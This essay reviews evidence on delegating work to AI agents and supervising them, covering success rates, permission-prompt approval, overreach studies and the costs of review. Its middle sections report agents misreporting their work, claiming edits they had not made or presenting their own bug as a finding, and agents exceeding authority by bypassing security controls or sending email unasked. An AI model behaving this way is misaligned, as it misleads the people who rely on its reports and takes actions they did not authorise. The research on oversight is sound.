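OpenAI's researchers aren't typical, since they work for a company that is trying to automate research. Their habits show that not everyone is reluctant to delegate to agents, but we can't infer from them whether an accountant or a sales manager delegates too little. Another limitation is that run time includes time agents spend on failed work.

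### How much would be enough?

In a November follow-up with the same main title, OpenAI estimated that its agents finished, without any help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that people gave them. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

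A failure rate above one half may sound like a reason to keep the work, but it depends on what a failure costs. Let *T* be the time a person would need to do the task, *p* the chance that the agent succeeds, and *d* the time spent writing the request and checking the result. Suppose the person redoes every failure she notices, misses a share *m* of the failures, and loses *L* more from each one she misses than from doing the work herself. Delegating then pays when:

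pT − d > (1 − p)m(L + T) − (1 − p)mT

The two *T* terms on the right cancel, because a person who misses a failure doesn't spend time redoing it but has counted that time in her loss. This leaves:

pT − d > (1 − p)mL

Suppose Ruth needs to analyze why clients leave, which would take her three hours. An agent has a 46% chance of getting it right, and she needs 45 minutes to make the request and check the result. If she notices every failure, delegating saves her about 38 minutes on average. If she misses one failure in ten, about 5% of these analyses will contain a mistake she doesn't know about. She should then do the analysis herself if each such mistake would lose her more than about 12 hours.

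The same sum shows why we can't tell from an agent's success rate whether people delegate too little. With three-hour tasks and 45 minutes of overhead, delegating saves time on average whenever the agent has more than a 25% chance of success, if the user catches every failure. If the agent's chances on 100 such tasks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, someone who delegates every task above 25% will see it succeed 62.5% of the time and save about 84 hours. Someone who delegates only those above 80% will see it succeed 90% of the time but save 39 hours, about 45 fewer.

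We would therefore not expect OpenAI's 46% if its researchers delegated only tasks that seemed sure to succeed. But the 46% is an average over the tasks they chose to delegate, and agents may do worse on the tasks they kept. To find out whether its researchers should delegate more, OpenAI would have to give agents a random sample of the tasks the researchers now keep.

Judging by the quality of the work can give a different answer. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

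*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models in an earlier round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of Epoch's requirements for a piece of work. That counts as a failure, because Epoch would reject the work or send it back. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A person could correct the limit in a minute, but only after noticing that the finding was false.

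Epoch is therefore right, by its own standard for finished work, not to hand these tasks over completely. It might still save time by asking an agent for a draft and fixing it. Epoch has also dropped basic chart-making from the tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Dropping tasks that agents have mastered makes delegation look less promising than it is across the whole job.

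Clients who hire freelancers face a similar choice about complete projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports how well agents do paid work such as architecture, animation and data analysis. As of July 2026, human evaluators judged the best agent's work at least as good as a professional's on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the test began. Developers have released stronger models since, but a client in July who wanted professional quality wasn't delegating too little by declining to give most such projects to an agent alone.

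### Trust, importance and competence

The insurance supervisors Leana studied delegated more to competent people and less when a decision was important. Two studies from 2026 give some idea of whether people treat AI agents the same way.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each person considered nine of 45 tasks, one from each area of life, such as travel, personal finance and mental health. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. They chose "the entire amount" 15% of the time and "none" 16%. On a scale from 0 to 4, travel averaged 2.40, and mental health and emotional support averaged 1.51.

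Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of how much automation people wanted. With the other factors held constant, people wanted about half a point more automation for each extra point of trust on a five-point scale. Those who had already used AI for the task wanted slightly more, as did those who expected to save money.

This resembles the link between delegation and good relationships in Yukl and Fu's survey, and has the same weakness, because the same person supplied both ratings. The trust question also asked how far people trusted the agent to complete the task, which comes close to asking whether it was competent, so the survey can't separate judgements of ability from the other parts of trust that Mayer and colleagues describe.

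A task's importance had surprisingly little effect on how much automation people wanted. They didn't want significantly less when a task affected the well-being of those they cared about, or their own long-term well-being or identity. But the researchers had already adjusted for differences between areas of life, which may have removed much of the difference in importance between, for example, mental health and travel. They also asked how much a task mattered, not how bad a mistake would be.

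A survey can only record what people expect to do, but *Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026) logged how 73 undergraduates handled 16 small jobs in a web application, such as creating a post or deleting a user. One group worked by hand. A second could work by hand or ask an AI assistant, and a third had the same choice but was told to use the assistant as much as possible.

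The students sent the assistant almost the same number of messages for deleting things as for looking them up, an average of 0.39 per task. If they were wary of risk, they should have used it less for deleting. The differences among the four types of job could easily be chance. Differences between students mattered much more, accounting for about half the variation. Even in the group told to rely on the assistant, some students used it rarely or never.

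The students lost nothing if the assistant deleted the wrong imaginary user, so the result doesn't show that people ignore risk when real work is at stake. Counting messages is also a crude measure of delegation, because a student who hands over a job in one clear message scores lower than one who has to explain it three times.

The students who did everything by hand didn't delegate too little either, at least in terms of time. They took an average of 48.2 seconds per task, compared with 46.6 for those told to favour the assistant and 51.9 for those with a free choice, and these differences could also be due to chance. The assistant did save clicks, which some people may value.

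Evidence from real work suggests that people do adjust to difficulty. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or changes after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of scientific task, they did so more often when the request needed more expertise. They may have been more careful with difficult work, or ChatGPT may have given worse answers to it, and either would be a sensible reason to look again.

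Data on agents built on Anthropic's models seem to show the opposite. People had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. But complex tasks aren't necessarily important, and approving the one step in a small edit is much easier than approving the thousands in a large program. Anthropic also thinks experienced users may take on more of the complex work. The figures somewhat overstate human involvement because Claude, which classified the actions, sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

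### Earlier experiments with algorithms

Before AI agents could carry out whole jobs, psychologists and economists studied whether people would let an algorithm make a single forecast or decision. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, participants forecast students' test scores and were paid more for accurate forecasts. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which was imperfect but more accurate than they were. About a third chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust each forecast by a few points.

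It made little difference how much participants could adjust the forecasts. People seemed to want some control, and a small amount was enough. Allowing small adjustments is an easy remedy for under-delegation if the adjustments do little harm, and participants who could make them earned more because they used the better forecasts.

People sometimes prefer a machine to a human. In *Rise of the Machines* (2022), Cindy Candrian and Anne Scherer reported that people were more willing to delegate decisions to an AI than to another person, particularly when they stood to lose something. This fits Freundt and colleagues' later finding that people would pay about half as much to avoid having a coin toss decide for them as to avoid having a stranger decide.

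Andreas Fügener and colleagues found a different obstacle the same year, in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*. Participants classified images and could pass some to an AI that was better at the task overall. They appreciated the help and tried to delegate sensibly, but they were poor at telling which images they would get wrong, so delegating didn't improve their results. When the AI chose which images to pass to the people, together they did better than the AI alone. People who misjudge themselves this way will keep some tasks they should delegate and delegate others they should keep, even if they don't dislike machines.

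These results are some years old, and the machines in them produced a forecast or a label. A user can nearly always edit what a modern agent produces, so few people now face the all-or-nothing choice that put off Dietvorst's participants. The newer studies also weaken the case for a general aversion to AI. Dizon and colleagues found that some students handed over nearly everything and others almost nothing. The 2026 survey found that people trusted an AI agent less than a human worker (average scores of 3.02 and 3.41 out of 5), but trusted a person and an AI together about as much as a person alone.

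Many of the survey's participants described in their own words how they would like to divide the work with AI. One wanted an agent to find a time for an appointment but ask before confirming it. Of the answers the researchers could classify, 48% asked the AI to carry out a task or produce the result itself, and only 9% explicitly kept the right to review, approve or override. Other participants may have taken that right for granted. The researchers also put the question only to people who wanted the AI to do at least part of the task.

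### Which human causes carry over?

The reasons managers hold on to work don't all apply equally well to software, and researchers have tested few of them with AI agents.

Fehr and colleagues thought that principals kept control because they expected to regret delegating. Someone who lets an AI agent rewrite a document might feel the same regret if their own version was better. But they can usually restore the old version, whereas a principal in the card game was stuck with the agent's choice. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of AI agents' actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Neither the 2026 survey nor Dizon and colleagues' experiment measured regret, so any effect it has on delegation to AI agents is still a guess.

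Being overruled should matter even less, because an AI agent has no recognised right to insist on its choice and its user can stop it halfway through. Dietvorst and colleagues' experiment is the closest test of this, since people were much more willing to use the forecasting model when they didn't have to accept its exact answer. But unlike the agents in the card game, a forecasting model doesn't ignore recommendations, and nobody in these experiments with machines had to watch an AI choose against their advice.

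Pfeffer and colleagues found that managers overrated work they believed they had supervised. Similarly, a user who has approved 40 of an agent's steps might rate the result higher than one who reads it only at the end, and so keep approving steps. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same AI-written report and varying how much they believed they had guided it. None of the 2026 studies did this. Anthropic's figures on its own staff don't test it either, because they rely on Claude's ratings of whether the work succeeded, not the staff's.

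Blame could make people more reluctant to delegate to an agent than to a colleague. Bartling and Fischbacher's players kept more of the blame when they delegated to a die than when they delegated to a person. If observers treat an AI agent like the die, Ruth will escape less of the blame for an agent's report than for Daniel's. The 2026 survey is only weak evidence for this. Steffel's participants were more willing to delegate unappealing choices that affected other people, but the survey's participants were no more willing to use an AI for tasks that affected others. They may have realised that it would be hard to shift blame onto software, or they may not have had unappealing choices in mind.

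Some managers keep work because they like doing it, though few admit it. In the survey, people who worried that an AI would make life less exciting or fulfilling wanted slightly less automation, even after the researchers controlled for trust. For each point on the scale, the effect was about a sixth as large as the effect of trust. A person who enjoys writing to friends loses something by delegating it, even if the agent writes well, so keeping the task isn't necessarily a mistake.

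The most direct evidence concerns the time and effort of explaining a job. In 2025, Anthropic's engineers complained about how long it took to tell an agent what they already knew. In usage logs from the following months, people most often interrupted an agent to supply missing context or a correction. In Dizon and colleagues' experiment, students had to write a request, wait for the assistant and look at the result, and on jobs of less than a minute these steps used up whatever time the assistant saved. Handing over a longer job could save more time, but the user may also have more to explain.

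## Does close supervision of AI agents catch errors, and what does it cost?

Someone who delegates a job to an AI agent still has to decide how closely to watch it. The closest supervision in common use is answering a permission prompt before every action. This is much as if Ruth sat beside Daniel and approved each figure before he typed it.

### Almost always yes

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company published the figure in August to explain why an automated check, called auto mode, would approve or block most actions for the user.

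A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them. To find out whether reviewers notice dangerous commands, researchers have to plant some.

Anthropic tested whether people supervising a coding agent would refuse a dangerous command. It used 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, including all but 6 of those the testers had refused.

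The testers weren't working on their own projects, and a developer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should also have made them more careful. Tiredness may not explain all of the fall from 17% to 5%, because the people who get through 50 prompts may be the ones who click fastest. Anthropic was also studying its own product, and the result supported a change it wanted to make. The exact figure of 13.6% may therefore not apply to ordinary work, but it would have to be wrong by a very large amount for the protection to be good.

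Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and because users chose their own mode, they may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

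Many users had already turned off the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks, so for these users the practical alternative to an automated check was no check.

People can do better than Anthropic's testers did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those 7. They spent 142 seconds supervising, or about 8 seconds per action.

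Several differences could explain the gap. Yan described each action in plain language, whereas a developer has to work out what a command will do. More than a third of the actions were out of bounds, which gave participants good reason to stay alert, and the day ended after 18 actions. Participants also seem to have thought about consequences. Only 7 of 34 let the agent announce publicly that the user was travelling, but 30 let it phone the airport to confirm a flight. Some of those 30 may have been glad of the call, although it counted as overreach in the experiment.

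Reducing the number of prompts didn't make people more careful. Another group in Yan's study first chose whether to allow, forbid or be asked about each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the out-of-bounds actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who saw every action. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel protected. But Yan assigned some of the rule-setters without randomising, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

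### Why a plan is easier to judge

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. One reason may be that a plan describes what users want, which is something they know about.

Suppose an agent plans to warn Ruth about every client whose orders fell last quarter. She knows that schools always order less in the summer, so by reviewing the plan she can prevent a dozen false warnings with one correction. If she approved each step instead, she would see the agent open a spreadsheet, select a column and apply a formula, and she could reasonably approve all three without noticing the mistake.

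*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action can't always be judged on its own. For example, deleting a folder is harmless if the agent has just copied it, but the files are lost if the copy failed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists what a person approving steps has to keep in mind, including the agent's goals, its plan, its current state and what it has already done. A plan puts much of this in one place, and the user can change the plan before the agent starts work.

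The 39% doesn't measure how often users catch errors, though. Nobody planted bad plans to see whether users would notice them, and users may reject a sound plan because they have changed their minds or prefer another approach. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) also notes that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details it leaves out, such as the right command applied to the wrong folder.

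An agent may not follow the plan a user approved. In the Reddit posts analyzed in *Babysitting AI Agents*, 11.5% of reported failures were departures from the expected course of work, including from approved plans, compared with 1.8% for unsuitable plans. People post about what annoys them, so these aren't true failure rates, but they suggest that users who approve a plan still need to check the result.

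### The failures people don't notice

The best argument for close supervision is that an agent's worst mistakes may be hard to see afterwards. *Babysitting AI Agents* reviewed 163,487 posts and found 4,367 that described an agent handling a delegated task in a way its user didn't expect. It sorted these failures into 23 kinds, the most common being carrying on without making progress (15.4% of failures) and ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%). In another 10.3%, the agent reported work it hadn't done. One agent said it had updated 15 files, and the user later found that one was unchanged.

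The researchers then asked 73 experienced users to rate short scenarios based on the posts. Each user rated five kinds of failure on how serious they were and how easy they would be to notice. Users tended to rate the more serious kinds as harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61 across the 23 kinds). They rated bypassing a security control as the most serious, at 4.24 out of 5, and needless requests for permission as among the least serious, at 1.93.

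These are opinions about scenarios, and users may have rated some failures as more serious because they would be hard to spot. Still, a user who checks only for obvious mistakes will probably miss some of the serious ones.

Most failures didn't put these users off delegating. The clearest deterrent was an agent getting round a security control, for which users' willingness to delegate again averaged 2.14 out of 5. Users who had experienced a particular failure were about 0.9 points more willing to delegate again than those who only thought it could happen, and they rated it as less serious and easier to notice.

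Experience may have taught users that they could cope with agents' failures. But the researchers recruited people who use agents often, so they missed anyone who had stopped using them because of a failure. Users can also report only the failures they noticed, which would make failures seem easier to notice than they are.

After a failure, users most often said they would change their instructions to the agent. They tended to restrict its permissions if it had exceeded its authority, and to check its output by hand if it had misreported its work. People who had experienced a failure favoured clearer instructions and more checking, while those who had only imagined one leaned more towards restricting permissions.

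Some users took the work back from the agent. One looked through everything an agent had changed, discarded all of it and made the small fix by hand. The user then set clearer limits on each task and stopped relying on the agent's own summaries. Another abandoned an overcomplicated piece of work and told the agent not to write code until they had agreed on the scope. Both users rated the failure as slight or not serious at all and were willing to delegate again. A manager who took back an employee's work this readily would cause problems later, as Oticon's managers found.

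Taking work back from an agent can be the right choice. One Reddit user complained that an agent strayed so often that watching it made the job take several times longer than doing it alone. If that was accurate, doing the job alone would not have been under-delegating, although continuing to supervise the agent was micromanaging.

### Sent without asking

People may also want to supervise an agent that does the job properly. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science undergraduates use an agent called OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. When asked to write and send an email to a professor, the agent sent it without showing it to the students first.

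Most of the students thought the email was adequate or good, but all 20 named the lack of a confirmation step as the riskiest part of the task. On a five-point scale, they rated how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting at an average of 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks. One student had told the agent to send the email and still thought it should have stopped for a review. The researchers call this *delegation regret*, meaning regret that the agent acted beyond what its user would have authorised, even though it did the work well.

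The students were happy for the agent to search files, compare internships and plan a timetable without asking. They were also happy for it to identify which version of an assignment to submit, although a mistake could have lost them marks. The researchers think the students treated emails differently because an email reaches another person and can't be unsent, whereas they could check an assignment before submitting it.

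The email task also had the lowest success rating (3.70, compared with at least 4.30 for the others), so some of the discomfort may have been about quality. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, and the study tested only one agent, which sent emails without a preview. The study therefore can't separate irreversibility from the other ways the email task differed. It does suggest that a single prompt before an irreversible action might satisfy people who would otherwise ask for many, especially as so few of an agent's actions are irreversible.

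### What a supervisor needs to see

In July 2026, the research institute Data & Society published a report based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Its authors, Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, argue that a person can't supervise an agent just by having a button to stop it. They set out four requirements:

- *Knowledge* of what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.
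- *Observation* of the steps and assumptions behind its output.
- *Control* over what it may do, such as which files it can open.
- *Intervention* early enough to prevent harm.

Companies tend to give users confirmation prompts, and sometimes control over the agent, because a prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

A supervisor who checks only an agent's answer can miss a mistake in its method. In one of the laboratory's tests, scientists asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to stand for all of them. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its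 answer.

Supervising an AI agent by reading a full record of its work can take a lot of effort. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to work out which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart from west to east. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that people who checked such records missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but it didn't make them more accurate.

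Looking for a few signs that the work has gone wrong may be a better use of time. One scientist in the laboratory checked an analysis of walking flies by plotting the positions of a left and a right leg. A fly's legs alternate as it walks, so the scientist could see at a glance that something was wrong if the two lines didn't alternate. But the plot couldn't reveal that every label was one video frame off, which can happen when an agent moves data between a programming language that counts from zero and another that counts from one.

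The laboratory cases show how errors go unnoticed, but not how often each kind of supervision catches them. They suggest that someone who knows the work and inspects the right part of it at the end may catch more errors than someone who approves every step.

### Did supervision slow anyone down?

According to Anthropic, teams that adopted auto mode produced about 25% more *pull requests* (proposed changes to a program's code). If dropping the approval prompts caused this, approving each step reduces output considerably. But team members chose whether to adopt auto mode, and keen users may already have been more productive. At a software company described below, developers who took up AI tools early were already far more productive than their colleagues before they did so.

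A trial run by METR avoided this problem by using a simulated coin toss to decide whether developers could use AI on each task. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report that the 16 developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed afterwards that it had saved them 20% of their time.

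The researchers also studied screen recordings of 74 tasks. When developers could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. A task that took 100 minutes without AI would take 119 with it, including roughly 11 minutes of review and 5 of waiting. Skipping both, even if it did no harm, would have saved only about 16 minutes, leaving the developers no faster than without AI. So review and waiting explain much of the slowdown only if AI saved little or no time on the rest of the work. The trial compared using AI with not using it, so it can't show what would have happened if the developers had reviewed less.

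Those tools are now old. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original trial were an estimated 18% faster with AI, and the new recruits an estimated 4% faster, but both estimates are uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. METR believes the true gains were probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Some also found it hard to say how long a task took, because they did other work while an agent was running.

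If an agent works for an hour while its user does something else, the task takes an hour but may take only a few minutes of the user's time. A study that records only how long tasks take will overstate how much of the user's time unsupervised delegation takes.

### More code than people can review

In June 2025, an executive at the company mentioned above told engineers to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. The estimated increase from using AI was about 46%, after allowing for changes that affected everyone.

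Because the number of active developers grew as well, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

People did more reviewing in total than before. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. The number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65, while the number no person had reviewed rose from 11 to 99.

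The company didn't have to undo a larger share of its changes, and AI-written changes weren't followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. Perhaps human review had been catching few serious mistakes, or automated review caught them instead. But counting undone changes and bug fixes would miss some security holes, as well as code that works now but will be hard to maintain. The company's results therefore show that people can supervise a smaller share of the work without an obvious fall in quality, but not that this is safe.

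With AI tools, the amount of code developers write can grow faster than the amount of software they release. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers. Those who had adopted successive AI tools, up to agents that work on their own, saved 180% more changes to their code, but worked on only 50% more projects and released 30% more software. MIT Sloan reports that more new apps reached the main app stores without a matching rise in downloads.

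Demirer and colleagues think people are the bottleneck, because someone still has to review the code and prepare it for release. They estimate how easily AI-assisted work can replace human effort at the next stage, and get an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means not very easily. A simplified version of their model shows what this implies. Let A be the amount of AI-assisted work arriving at a stage and H the human effort there, with both starting at 1. If the two matter equally:

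output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI-assisted work (A) rises by 180% and human work (H) stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even an unlimited supply of AI-assisted work would raise it by no more than 26%. But if people could also do 25% more at their stage, output would rise by 53%. These figures assume that the two kinds of work have equal weight, but they show why an hour of a reviewer's time can be worth more than a faster agent.

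None of these studies isolates the cost of supervision. METR's trials measured the whole effect of using AI, He and colleagues followed a company where output and review changed together, and the human work in Demirer and colleagues' model includes much besides supervising agents. *ParallelPilot* (2026) comes a little closer because it changed how people supervised. In an experiment with 16 people, a tool for keeping track of several coding agents helped participants finish more tasks, run more agents at once and spend less effort tracking them. But it didn't improve their sense of control, and some felt they knew the code less well. To measure the cost directly, researchers would have to give people the same agent and tasks, and randomly assign how closely they supervised.

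### Ruth's sum with an agent

Until someone runs that experiment, a break-even calculation can at least show which factors matter. All numbers here are illustrative. Suppose Ruth wants an analysis of why clients leave in each of her four regions. Each analysis would take her 180 minutes. If she uses an agent, she spends 10 minutes on the request, the agent works for 60 minutes, and she spends 20 minutes checking the result. If the result is wrong, she does the analysis herself.

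Left alone, the agent gets 60% of the analyses right. If Ruth watches and corrects it as it goes, it gets 80% right. We assume for now that her final check catches every failure.

| Ruth's time, in minutes | One run, watched throughout | Four parallel runs, reviewed at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Writing requests | 10 | 40 |
| Watching | 60 | 0 |
| Checking results | 20 | 80 |
| Redoing failures, on average | 36 | 288 |
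| Total | 126 | 408 |
| Total per analysis | 126 | 102 |
| Saved per analysis | 54 | 78 |

Both arrangements are better than Ruth doing the work herself, but watching an agent takes 60 minutes and saves only 36 minutes of redoing. Watching would save time overall only if it raised the agent's success rate by more than 33 percentage points, from 60% to over 93%. Running four agents adds some work, since Ruth has to remember what each one is doing, but this would have to add more than 24 minutes to each analysis before watching them one at a time became the better choice.

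She also gets the results sooner. One watched run takes an hour and a half, including the request and the final check. She could start and check all four in two and a half hours, with half an hour free in the middle. On average, 2.4 of those four analyses would be right, compared with 0.8 from the single watched run.

The answer changes if her final check misses some mistakes, say one failure in ten. Four in every hundred unwatched analyses would then contain a mistake she doesn't know about, compared with two in every hundred watched ones. Watching would therefore prevent one hidden mistake in every 50 analyses. It would add a net 24 minutes per analysis, or 20 hours over the 50. She should watch if a hidden mistake would lose her more than 20 hours, on top of the time to do the analysis. A wrong figure in an internal note probably wouldn't, but one that led her to drop a profitable region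 might.

All this assumes that watching the agent helps Ruth catch its errors. If she spends the hour approving prompts, as Anthropic's testers did, she may hardly raise the success rate. Reading the agent's plan is much more likely to be worth her time. If that takes five minutes, it only has to raise the success rate by three percentage points to justify the time.

Yan's participants needed 8 seconds per action. At that rate, Ruth can approve 50 prompts in less than seven minutes. Her main burden is having to stay nearby, because the agent stops at each prompt until she answers.

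Even the time spent clicking adds up over many sessions. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous and she caught 13.6% of those, she would spend about 16 hours answering about 7,400 prompts for each dangerous command she stopped. That might be worth the time to save the customer database. But an automated check could stop most of those commands without her, leaving her free to focus on emails, payments and deletions that nobody can reverse.

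### A supervisor's time

The sum leaves out the effect of supervision on motivation, which mattered a great deal for Daniel. People may hold back effort when a manager controls them, but nobody has shown that close supervision demotivates an AI agent. Ruth can interrupt an agent forty times, throw away its work and start again, and it won't resent her or withhold its next idea. So far, the measured downside of supervising agents is the time and attention it takes from the supervisor.

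This reduces one drawback of close supervision, but the supervision also achieves less, because an agent may not remember a correction unless Ruth writes it down. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that some developers turn repeated corrections into standing instructions for later runs. Spending ten minutes on such instructions is more like the three hours Ruth spent briefing Daniel than another Monday beside his desk, because it prepares the agent for later work.

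Some of the same developers handed routine checking to other agents but did part of it themselves so they would still understand their own code. Ruth might do the same with one region's analysis. She would lose 78 minutes, by the calculation above, but could better tell when the other three analyses were wrong.
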